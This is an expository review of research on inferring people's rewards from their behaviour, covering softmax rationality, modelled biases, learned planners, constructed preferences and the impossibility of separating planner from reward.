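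These researchers accept that people pursue a reward (claim A), but they don't think errors are independent random slips (the simple form of claim C). Most of them keep the softmax rule but apply it to the values the person perceives instead of the true ones. These perceived values are hard to infer, and several of the main methods for doing so assume that, in some tasks, the person pursues exactly the reward the researcher wrote down (claim B).

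### The student who misses a deadline

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Psychologists call this underestimate the planning fallacy.

Suppose the paper really takes six weeks, meeting the deadline is worth 10 to the student, and two more free weeks before starting are worth 2.2. The student can start six or four weeks before the deadline. A student who thinks the work will take two weeks expects to meet the deadline either way, and so compares 10 with 12.2. With β = 1, the odds of the later start are exp(2.2), or about 9 to 1.

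Now suppose a researcher knows the value of the free weeks and the true length of the work, and assumes that the student knows it too. Let D be the unknown value of meeting the deadline. On this model the early start earns D, while the later start earns 2.2 and misses the deadline. Odds of 9 to 1 for the later start imply that 2.2 − D = 2.2, so D is zero. The researcher concludes that the student does not care about the deadline, and would become more confident of this after watching the student write more papers. If the researcher had known that D was 10, the model would have predicted a late start for about one paper in 2,400.

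A researcher who allows for the student's overoptimism can't infer anything about D from the starting date, because the student expects to meet the deadline whether they start early or late. The researcher needs other evidence, such as how late the student works in the final week.

Assuming the wrong bias can do as much harm as ignoring bias. Shah and colleagues point out that a researcher who attributed the student's behaviour to a taste for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that acted on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

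### Writing the bias into the model

The most direct remedy is to write a known bias into the model of the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and delays in days, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which feels like $55. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

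Their main example is an agent walking through a small town looking for somewhere to eat. Suppose a donut gives 8 units of reward when eaten and takes away 6 one step later, while a meal at the vegetarian cafe gives 2 and then 4. The cafe's total reward is 6 and the donut's is 2. If the donut store is three steps away and the cafe five, the discounted values with k = 1 are 0.80 for the donut and 0.90 for the cafe, so the agent sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the values are 5.0 for the donut and 1.7 for the cafe, so the agent goes in.

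An agent who fails to foresee this is called naive. A sophisticated agent predicts the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the donut store. They differ in one term of the planning equation. The naive agent assumes that its later self will weigh rewards as it does now, while the sophisticated agent works out what its later self will choose. Both then apply the softmax rule to the discounted values.

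Evans and colleagues infer preferences by calculating how well each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and agent types explains the observed path. In one test, the agent ate at the donut store on two trips out of three and took a detour to the cafe on the other. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe. A model without the bias inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

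Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought that the agent preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is hard to tell from an even split. The agent was fictional, so the test could only show which explanations people find plausible. In another experiment, people who did not know what the agent knew tended to explain its path by false beliefs or simple preferences, and less often by temptation. For example, an agent who walked past the nearer of two donut stores might not have known that it was open. A method with hand-written biases can compare such explanations, but only if the researcher has thought to include them.

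### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, attribute people's errors to wrong beliefs about what their actions will do, as when a driver brakes too late on ice. They keep the soft Bellman equations but replace the true transition probabilities with the ones the person believes. The person is then modelled as near-optimal under those beliefs, which the researcher has to infer.

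The researchers first record people on tasks with known rewards and search for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable. They then hold those beliefs fixed and infer what the person wants in new tasks. The first step needs several tasks, because with only one, the researchers could explain almost any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal.

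The known rewards also matter. Reddy and colleagues note in a footnote that their method could in principle work without them, but that this "usually makes learning the correct internal dynamics too difficult". In a simulated grid world, a rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than random but much worse than Reddy and colleagues' method. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the simulated person understood the world correctly, failed to recover the reward.

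They also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, each a separate task with a known reward. People crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The fitted beliefs described a game that ran more slowly than the real one, and explained the players' actions better than the real physics did.

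The researchers then used these beliefs to help the players. For each key press, the software worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there in the real game. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game had carried out the actions they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

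The help worked, but this is only indirect evidence about what the players believed. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might make landing easier for anyone. Nobody can observe the players' true beliefs and compare them with the fitted ones. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but be unable to plan with it quickly enough, which would produce much the same behaviour.

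### Learning the planner from examples

Listing biases one at a time is slow, and the list may never be complete. Shah and colleagues therefore asked whether a neural network could learn the whole planner from data. Their network takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. It should learn people's biases by training on their behaviour in tasks with known rewards. For a new task, the researcher keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward until the network's policy matches what the person did.

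The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that people plan in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have different biases in different tasks. The second, Assumption 2b, is claim B almost word for word: "We know what reward function the demonstrator is optimizing for some tasks." They also tried replacing it with Assumption 2a, which requires only that the person be close to optimal. In that version, the network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, and then the researcher adjusts the network and the unknown rewards together.

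They tested these ideas on simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to one of the two kinds of hyperbolic discounting. They simulated each of these six types with and without softmax noise. When the rewards were known, the network learned from 7,000 examples and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new tasks. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward. The following percentages are averages of the published scores within each group.

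| Model of the planner | No noise | Softmax noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network that assumes the softmax rule | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on known-reward tasks (2b) | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network adjusted without known rewards (2a) | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact near-optimal planner, no network | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

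Among the networks, those that learned the biases did best overall, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a network, which can plan only approximately. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, an exact planning calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward and the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. The exact calculation also did better for every biased planner without noise, even though it did not account for their biases.

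The noisy planners complicate this conclusion. For a simulated person who followed the softmax rule and had no other bias, the exact calculation recovered only 8.7%, against 91.4% for the network trained on known rewards. The exact calculation scored close to the network that assumed perfect planning, which suggests that it failed because it made the wrong assumption about noise. Since real people are noisy, the case for learning the planner looks stronger in these figures than in the headline finding. But the simulated people were built to pursue the known rewards, so the experiment could not test Assumption 2b.

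Another result shows why some such assumption is necessary. When the researchers trained the network and the rewards together, without known rewards or a perfect planner to start from, the network predicted the perfect planner's moves on new maps 72% of the time, better than any other version. Yet acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The network had learned to predict the behaviour without separating the person's goals from their way of planning.

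### Errors that repeat

Another approach assumes only that people are consistent, without specifying their biases. Under the ordinary maximum-entropy model with a known reward, the route a person took yesterday doesn't help predict the one they will take today. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, changed this by applying the softmax rule to whole policies. In their model, a person adopts a policy with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected total reward, and then keeps to it.

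In a simplified version, the driver picks a habitual route with the softmax probabilities from the earlier example, then follows it on 90% of mornings. After four mornings in a row on Market Street, the chance that the driver takes it on the fifth is about 0.90, whereas the ordinary model would still put it at 0.26.

Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a string of random numbers into a policy. The training requires the reward but no human data. The researchers then update the probability of each policy as they watch a person act.

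They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game where two players cook and deliver soup together. On all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary softmax model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained directly on other people's games, despite having less than three minutes of play to adapt to each person.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the softmax rule, because Laidlaw and Dragan did not fit β to the human players. They set it to 10 after finding that simulated players scored almost nothing with much more noise. A β of zero is random guessing, so a fitted β should have done at least about as well as random guessing. The new model's advantage is still informative, because it comes from using a person's past actions, which the ordinary model cannot do with any single value of β.

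Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if the softmax rule cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from behaviour either. Their conclusion follows only if the players were pursuing the known reward. A driver who takes Market Street every morning may have a bad habit or may like Market Street. If the reward is fixed in advance as travel time, the model has to treat the choice as a bad habit.

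### People who are still learning

Some errors disappear with practice. Suppose the driver in the log had just moved to town and took the river road on ten mornings soon after arriving to see what it was like. Fitting all 100 mornings gives a weight of −0.61 per minute, as before. Leaving out those ten changes the weight to about −1.08. The first fit treats the driver's exploration as less concern about lost time.

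Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, measured this kind of mistake in simulation. Their simulated person learned to cross a slippery grid by trial and error, and the observer had to work out which of 25 possible rewards the person was pursuing. A random guess would give the true reward a probability of 4%. An observer who wrongly assumed that the person had finished learning barely improved on this after 181 attempts. Observers who knew that the person was learning but were wrong about some details of the learning process usually did much better.

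Learners can even reveal more about their preferences than experts. Giles and Chan imagine a choice between two buttons that each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so an observer can't infer from their choices which fruit they like. A newcomer who presses the left button, gets a banana and presses left again probably likes bananas. The observer can infer this because the newcomer has a false belief about the buttons and the observer knows how that belief formed.

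In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) first consider a no-regret learner, whose average loss compared with the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero. They prove that, in general, an observer can reliably infer only the best action from such a learner. The proof uses a learner who always picks the same option, which would be faultless whether that option were the only good one or all the options were equally good.

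If the learner instead settles into the softmax rule, the frequencies of the worse options are also informative, and the observer can recover the whole reward with an average error that shrinks over time. The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it weakens when the learner rarely tries some options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that a perfect softmax chooser would have to know the exact value of every option, which is difficult for someone with limited reasoning ability.

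A simpler solution is to let people practise before recording them, and Giles and Chan see their results as justifying this common procedure. Practice should remove errors that come from unfamiliarity, but it may not remove a lasting bias such as overoptimism about deadlines.

### Letting β vary

A more modest change keeps the softmax rule but allows people to be more careful in some situations than in others. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) gives each state its own β, so a driver could be reliable on familiar roads and erratic at a confusing junction. This makes it even harder to separate β from the reward. If the driver often takes a wrong turning at one junction, the cause could be a low β there or a low penalty for the extra minutes.

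Lerner tries to separate people's reward from their mistakes by studying several people and assuming that they share one reward but make mistakes in different places. Under this model, the two cannot be separated using data from only one person. The justification for the assumption is that people who receive the same clear instructions will pursue the same objective. The assumption is weaker than claim B, since the shared objective need not be the one in the instructions, but it fails if some players want to win and others want to finish quickly. Lerner planned to test it by asking players to judge each other's attempts, but did not carry out most of the planned experiments.

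*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* sets β separately for each judgement. A language model estimates the probability that a bias influenced the person's choice of answer, and β falls smoothly towards zero as this probability rises.

In the main experiment, the biased answer won three quarters of the comparisons in the training data. A model trained with the variable β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. The gains depended on how accurately the detector recognised each type of bias. They exceeded 80 percentage points for all 21 types it recognised with over 85% accuracy, and were at most 1 point for the four types on which it did little better than chance.

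The researchers simulated the biased judgements and assumed that a person would truly prefer the correct answer. That is reasonable for a probability puzzle but harder to defend for questions of taste, which have no correct answers to use in tuning the detector. The researchers also acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model decides which of people's stated preferences to discount.

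### When the calibration player wants something else

Many of these methods need claim B to learn about the planner. Reddy and colleagues use known rewards to find people's beliefs, Shah and colleagues use them to train the planner under Assumption 2b, and Laidlaw and Dragan use a known reward to build their distribution over policies. Researchers have good reason to do this, since they cannot separate a reward from a planner using behaviour alone. But a calibration player can look biased if they have an aim that the known reward leaves out, just as the driver who likes the river looked careless.

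Suppose the calibration task is a game in which the player can take a coin worth 4 points straight away or walk to the next screen for a coin worth 6. The researcher assumes that the player wants only points, but the player also dislikes the walk as much as losing 3 points. The near coin is therefore worth 4 to the player and the far coin 3. With β = 1, the player takes the near coin 73% of the time.

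A softmax player with β = 1 who cared only about points would take the near coin 12% of the time. To explain the difference, the researcher tries adding a bias, short-sightedness, in which a reward on the next screen counts for only a fraction δ of its value. The model matches the player's choices exactly if 4 − 6δ = 1, so δ is one half. The researcher concludes that the player heavily undervalues anything that takes time.

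The next task has an unknown reward. The player can hear one song immediately or another after the same delay as before, this time without having to do anything. The player likes the songs equally, is happy to wait, and picks each half the time. The researcher believes the player counts delayed rewards at half their value, and so infers that the player likes the second song twice as much as the first.

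An assistant that used this calibration to help the player would make the same error. It would treat the player's reluctance to walk as a weakness and steer the player towards the far coin. Each time it succeeded, the player would gain 2 points but end up 1 unit worse off overall.

More varied calibration tasks could expose the problem. If the far coin were worth 10 points, the short-sighted model would predict that the player takes it 73% of the time, but a player with a fixed dislike of walking would take it 95% of the time. This check works because the short-sighted model is rigid. A flexible planner, such as a neural network, could learn to subtract 3 points from every far coin and so fit both cases. A network flexible enough to learn unfamiliar biases can also absorb unlisted aims.

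In Lunar Lander, players without assistance switched between actions only 18 times a minute. They may have thought the game was slow, or they may have wanted to save effort. With assistance the rate rose to 84, which suggests that they had not simply been saving effort, though effort may also have seemed more worthwhile once the craft responded as they intended.

One remedy is to estimate the player's own reward along with their beliefs. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) presents such a method, designed for neuroscience, where animals may not value a task as the experimenter does. In the test task, an agent steers through a virtual world towards a "firefly" that flashes briefly and disappears. The method computes good policies for a range of possible beliefs and rewards, then finds the combination that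 best explains the agent's movements. Effort can be part of the reward, so an agent may ignore a distant firefly because reaching it would take too much effort.

This approach avoids claim B but requires the researcher to describe the possible beliefs and rewards with a few well-chosen numbers. Daptardar and colleagues recovered the right numbers for simulated agents that belonged to the family they had specified. They caution that even the best fit to real data would not show that the animal belongs to that family.

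## The view that people pursue other aims, or no fixed reward

Someone may depart from the given reward without being careless or mistaken. Critics of claim B think people often want things the researcher left out, such as ease, interest, fairness, a familiar routine or a good impression on whoever is watching. Some also doubt claim A. They think people often work out what they want only when they have to choose, so there may be no stable reward function for a method to find.

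### Aims that the given reward leaves out

In the ultimatum game, a well-studied example, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) note in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* that responders tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

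Softmax noise alone can't explain why someone rejects an offer more than half the time. A responder who cares only about money accepts an offer of x dollars with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), which is at least one half for any β ≥ 0. A responder who usually turns down $1 must therefore want something besides money or hold a false belief, for example that refusing will bring better offers later.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are behind. Suppose a responder loses 0.4 units of reward for each dollar the proposer is ahead. Accepting $2 out of $10 leaves the proposer $6 ahead, so it is worth 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −0.4, while rejecting is worth 0. With β = 1, the responder accepts this offer 40% of the time. Accepting $3 is worth 1.4, and the responder accepts that offer 80% of the time.

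Fairness is only one of the aims people might pursue. The review *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* lists studies in which people accepted unfair offers from attractive proposers, and others in which people who had earned the money rejected unfair offers. It lists a sense of weakness as a reason to accept unfair offers and a feeling of powerlessness as a reason to reject them in retaliation. When such similar feelings can explain opposite choices, it is easy to find a motive for either choice after the fact.

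Pursuing an aim left out of the reward can look like a bias, but telling people the facts may help distinguish the two. Learning that the motorway is faster gives drivers a new reason to switch if they took the town road because they thought it was faster, but not if they took it because it demands less attention or is their usual route. Similarly, someone playing a game might pass up points out of curiosity or for enjoyment.

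### Preferences made at the moment of choice

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health and beauty, so preferences are not the basis of human motivation. In their account, a person making a choice first judges the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and finally decides. The weighing depends on the context, and the person may not have done it before the choice came up.

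Suppose the driver cares a lot about time on half of all mornings, with a weight of −2 per minute, and very little on the others, with a weight of −0.2. Fitting the maximum-entropy model to all the mornings together gives a weight of about −0.63, which is wrong for every morning. If the difference depends on whether the driver has an early meeting, the researcher can add meetings to the model. That won't help if the driver has no settled view of how time compares with comfort and weighs them afresh each day.

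Some values may not be comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. They call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that people have such gaps.

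A small improvement to one option can help distinguish a gap from indifference. Suppose the person would choose to stay half the time, even if offered a slightly better flat in the home country. Under the softmax rule, staying must then be worth the same as moving, whichever flat the person has. The rule therefore predicts that the person would choose each flat half the time if offered both, but anyone would pick the better one. No reward function with a single β can reproduce all three choices. A model in which noise increases when options are hard to compare could reproduce them, so the pattern suggests a gap but doesn't prove one.

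Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also stress that people's aims depend on their roles, since the same person has different goals and obligations as a parent and as a worker. They apply this to raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, who usually judge which output better meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Someone who never cooks, for example, can still judge which of two recipes better answers a question. Claim B may therefore be more accurate while a person is acting in a role. But the reward inferred from the ratings reflects the rater's job, and may be a poor guide to what the rater wants outside work.

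Even a taste for fairness may not be fixed. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught* describes an experiment in which people responded to ultimatum offers before and after learning about someone else's preferences. The offers ranged from 90:10 to 10:90 splits, so some favoured the responder. The paper concludes that people can learn from others to dislike inequality, including inequality in their own favour. A researcher who measured the weight people put on fairness before the learning phase would therefore mispredict their choices after it.

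Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a place for reward functions, because they accept that people are usually willing to trade their values off against one another in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning travel or doing maths homework. The success of route models is therefore not evidence against their view. But on their view, a model that works well for commuting may fail for a choice of career or country. The paper is deliberately broad and keeps each argument short, so it makes a stronger case that people can lack stable rewards than that they usually do.

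### The axioms behind a reward function

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves exactly which preferences a reward function can represent. The result covers preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A reward function can represent a person's preferences only if they satisfy five axioms.

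1. **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** A person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which is preferred.
4. **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
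5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event t before both A and B multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the first four in the 1940s. Together they guarantee that we can give each history h a value, u(h), such that the person ranks gambles by their average value. The fifth axiom then says that

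u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

When B is an empty history with a value of zero and r(t) is the value of t on its own, the equation becomes u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A), which is a reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. Preferences have a reward function of this kind if and only if they satisfy all five axioms.

A wish for variety violates the fifth. Suppose the driver prefers whichever of the town road and the motorway they did not take yesterday. Because γ(t) cannot be negative, yesterday's road can shrink the difference between today's options but cannot reverse their order. The driver's preference does reverse, so no reward for single trips can represent it.

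*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that some tasks have no such reward function. Bowling and colleagues trace an example like this one to the fifth axiom. The researcher can fix the model by including yesterday's road in the description of today's state.

Some workplace norms violate the third axiom, independence, and these violations are harder to repair. Suppose a driver must keep the chance of arriving late to 10% or less, and otherwise wants to be as fast as possible. The motorway is never late, while a short cut is faster on average but late 20% of the time, so the driver prefers the motorway. Tossing a coin to choose between them is faster on average than the motorway and late only 10% of the time, so the driver likes the coin toss best. Independence rules this out, because it requires any mix of the motorway and a less preferred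 route to be worse than the motorway alone. Remembering past trips would not help, since the driver's rule concerns the probability of being late, not what has already happened.

Psychologists have documented many choices that break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that goals are distinct from behaviour, so someone could have goals that satisfy every axiom and still pursue them badly. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it makes claim A hard to test, because a researcher can attribute any inconsistent choice to poor planning.

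### People who know they are teaching

People also act differently depending on what they think a demonstration is for. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing someone else how to do it.

In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. The researchers told everyone which goal was correct. They promised the "do" group a bonus for reaching it, and the "show" group a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after watching them. Players could reach one of the goals by moving up and then right, or right and then up. Those who went right first seemed for longer to be heading to a different goal, in the lower right corner.

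The researchers' model of teaching assumes that the teacher thinks about what an observer would conclude. The probability of showing a path is proportional to

(the probability the observer would give the true goal after seeing the path)^α

where α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative paths. Suppose an observer would be 90% sure of the goal after one path and 60% sure after another of the same length. With α = 4, the teacher picks the clearer path 84% of the time, whereas the softmax rule gives each path a half if length is all that matters.

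For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people in the "show" group took the clearer route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 in the "do" group. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the "show" group still swerved more often on the way.

The second experiment, also with 60 people, used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points, and the players knew which were safe. The "show" group visited a wider range of safe colours and sometimes looped back, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the "do" group. Yet the two groups won about the same number of points.

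Steps carried no penalty in this game, so looping over safe tiles left the score unchanged. The teachers therefore pursued the given reward as successfully as the other participants, while choosing paths that sent a message. The maximum-entropy model treats paths with equal rewards as equally likely, so it cannot explain why teachers favoured the informative ones. In later work, Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that a demonstrator's pauses, repetitions and exaggerations can all carry meaning. A softmax model would probably treat many of these as errors.

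A standard inverse reinforcement learning method recovered the true values of the tiles more accurately from the "show" paths, where people were teaching, even though it assumed that they were only doing the task.

The researchers paid the "show" groups for their partners' success, so those participants may have been pursuing the reward on offer, and the experiments do not show that people have a natural urge to teach. They matter for claim B because they show that the points in a game do not always include everything the players stand to gain.

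### People who know they are training an AI

Treiman and colleagues tested whether people change their choices when they know an AI will learn from them. Participants played 24 rounds of the ultimatum game as responders, with offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers supposedly came from a person and half from an AI. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it.

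In the first experiment, 110 people learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. The people training the AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, but the two groups treated offers of $4 to $6 alike.

These participants may have been investing in better offers for themselves. The second experiment therefore added a group of 107 people whose choices would train an AI that only others would face, alongside 127 people who would face the AI they trained and a control group of 101. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two training groups. TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes a further version, with similar results, in which people knew that nobody in the study would face the trained AI.

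Fairness cost participants very little in these experiments. If each offer came up equally often, a participant who rejected every offer of $1 to $3 gave up an average of five cents in total. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which may have made them think about how they appeared to the researchers. This could help explain why the effect persisted even when nobody would benefit from the training.

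Participants treated offers from the AI and from people much the same. In contrast, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that in all five games it tested, people made choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI. The announcement about training and the identity of the partner are therefore separate influences, and a researcher may need to allow for both.

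Two later papers make self-interest a less likely explanation. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session, including their own. Accepting unfair offers would have earned them more at the time and taught the AI to accept low offers later, but participants still rejected them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to train an AI to be fair. When they returned for another session and learned that their choices would not train anything, they kept the changed behaviour, which the researchers concluded had become a habit.

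Such a change would distort an inferred reward. Suppose people normally accept an offer of $3 out of $10 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time when they think they are training an AI. With β = 1 and the fairness formula from earlier, the inferred penalty for each dollar by which the proposer is ahead rises from 0.54 to 0.75. The lower value would better predict how these people treat an ordinary offer, and the higher value would better predict how they want an AI to behave.

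### Adding the missing aims to the reward

Defenders of reward functions can reply that people value fairness, teaching, habit and variety, so a researcher only needs to add these to the reward. Daptardar and colleagues took this approach when they included effort in the reward for the firefly task.

This reply works in almost every case if there is enough freedom in choosing the reward. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward that can depend on the whole history can represent any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. The reward for an event is then the amount it adds to the value of everything that came before. But a reward this flexible can fit any behaviour, just as the log-probability reward could fit any split of the driver's mornings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same objection to unrestricted utility functions.

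Adding terms in this way protects claim A from contrary evidence by making it untestable. The claim can be tested only if the researcher fixes the added terms in advance and uses them to predict choices that were not used in the fitting.

The fairness formula can fail such a test. It predicts that the responder who accepted $2 out of $10 on 40% of occasions should accept $20 out of $100 only 2% of the time, because both the money and the inequality are ten times larger. Treiman and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted more unfair offers when the stakes were higher. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for people who usually reject such offers at low stakes. A researcher could let the dislike of inequality grow more slowly than the money, then test the new formula at untested stakes.

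Ho and colleagues' model of teaching does better. Most of its specific predictions about which paths people would choose were right. It also explained the "show" group's choices in the second experiment better than an ordinary softmax planner did, even though the planner's noise level was adjusted to fit the data. The ordinary planner did better for the "do" group, so the teaching model was not flexible enough to fit anything. However, the teaching model had more adjustable parameters, and the researchers fitted both models separately to each group and each set of tile values, so the comparison did not test how well either model predicts new data.

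The AI-training results are harder to explain with one added aim. If people rejected unfair offers only because they wanted the AI to learn fairness, they should have stopped rejecting them when the training ended. A researcher could say they continued out of habit, but a habit inferred from that session alone just redescribes what happened. The explanation would be testable if it predicted how long the rejections would last or whether they would carry over to a different game.

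Adding a term to the reward function cannot account for some of the critics' cases. A reward function gives every option a number, so it must rank any two options or treat them as equal. It cannot represent a person who neither prefers one option nor considers them equal. It also cannot represent the rule about a 10% chance of being late. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives that keep several values separate, such as rewards that are lists of numbers.

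Even when the reply succeeds, it requires giving up claim B. If a model must include a fairness term to explain how people play the ultimatum game, money was not their whole reward. A researcher would have to find out from another source how much those people care about fairness before using the game to measure β or learn about their biases.

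## What behaviour can and cannot show about the reward behind it

Suppose a driver takes Market Street on nearly half of all mornings, although the motorway is a minute faster. The driver might not bother to choose carefully between two similar routes, might wrongly believe that Market Street is just as fast, or might like the shops there. Each of the three views favours one of these explanations. A longer log of the driver's trips would not show which is right, because all three explanations can match any route frequencies in the log.

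Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. They assume the researcher already knows the person's policy perfectly and only has to work out which planner and reward produced it.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

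The basic argument takes three steps.

1. Pick any policy, such as always taking the motorway, and any reward, such as one unit for each minute spent on the river road.
2. Define a planner that returns "always take the motorway" whatever reward it receives.
3. Given the river reward, this planner returns the observed policy, so the pair fits the behaviour perfectly. The same planner would fit equally well with any other reward.

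Armstrong and Mindermann also describe pairs in which the planner responds to the reward, which may seem less contrived than a pair whose planner ignores it. One planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, this planner reproduces the person's behaviour, and every slip and bad habit counts as what the person wanted. Another planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. If the reward is −1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else, this planner reproduces the same behaviour, but everything the person does counts as a mistake.

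The same reversal works for any planner p. Let −p be the planner that does with a reward R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p, given −R, does what p does with R. For example, a driver who takes the motorway every morning could be perfectly maximising a reward of −1 per minute of travel or perfectly minimising a reward of +1 per minute. In the second case, the driver likes being on the road but always chooses the route that takes the least time.

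Allowing for noise in people's choices does not show whether they are maximising or minimising a reward. A driver with a β of 0.61 and a reward of −1 per minute has the same choice probabilities as one with a β of −0.61 and a reward of +1 per minute, because the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. The two drivers would still behave identically if the city closed a road or built a drawbridge, so watching people in new environments cannot resolve this ambiguity, though it can resolve some others about the reward.

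An assistant would need to know which driver it was helping, since one wants the shortest trip and the other the longest. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to the case where no reward has been ruled out. Whatever the assistant does in that case, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

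When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, and the explanation that someone loves traffic but always fails to get what they want seems needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann test this intuition by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

1. Anyone with a program for a planner and reward that fit the behaviour can get a program for the policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
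2. Anyone with a program for the policy can get a program for each of the odd pairs above by adding a few short instructions. The odd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed version of the true explanation is about as simple as the true one.

The proof works for any programming language in which these extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that an explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the odd ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. They mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. If they are right, a preference for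 simplicity would count against the reasonable explanation.

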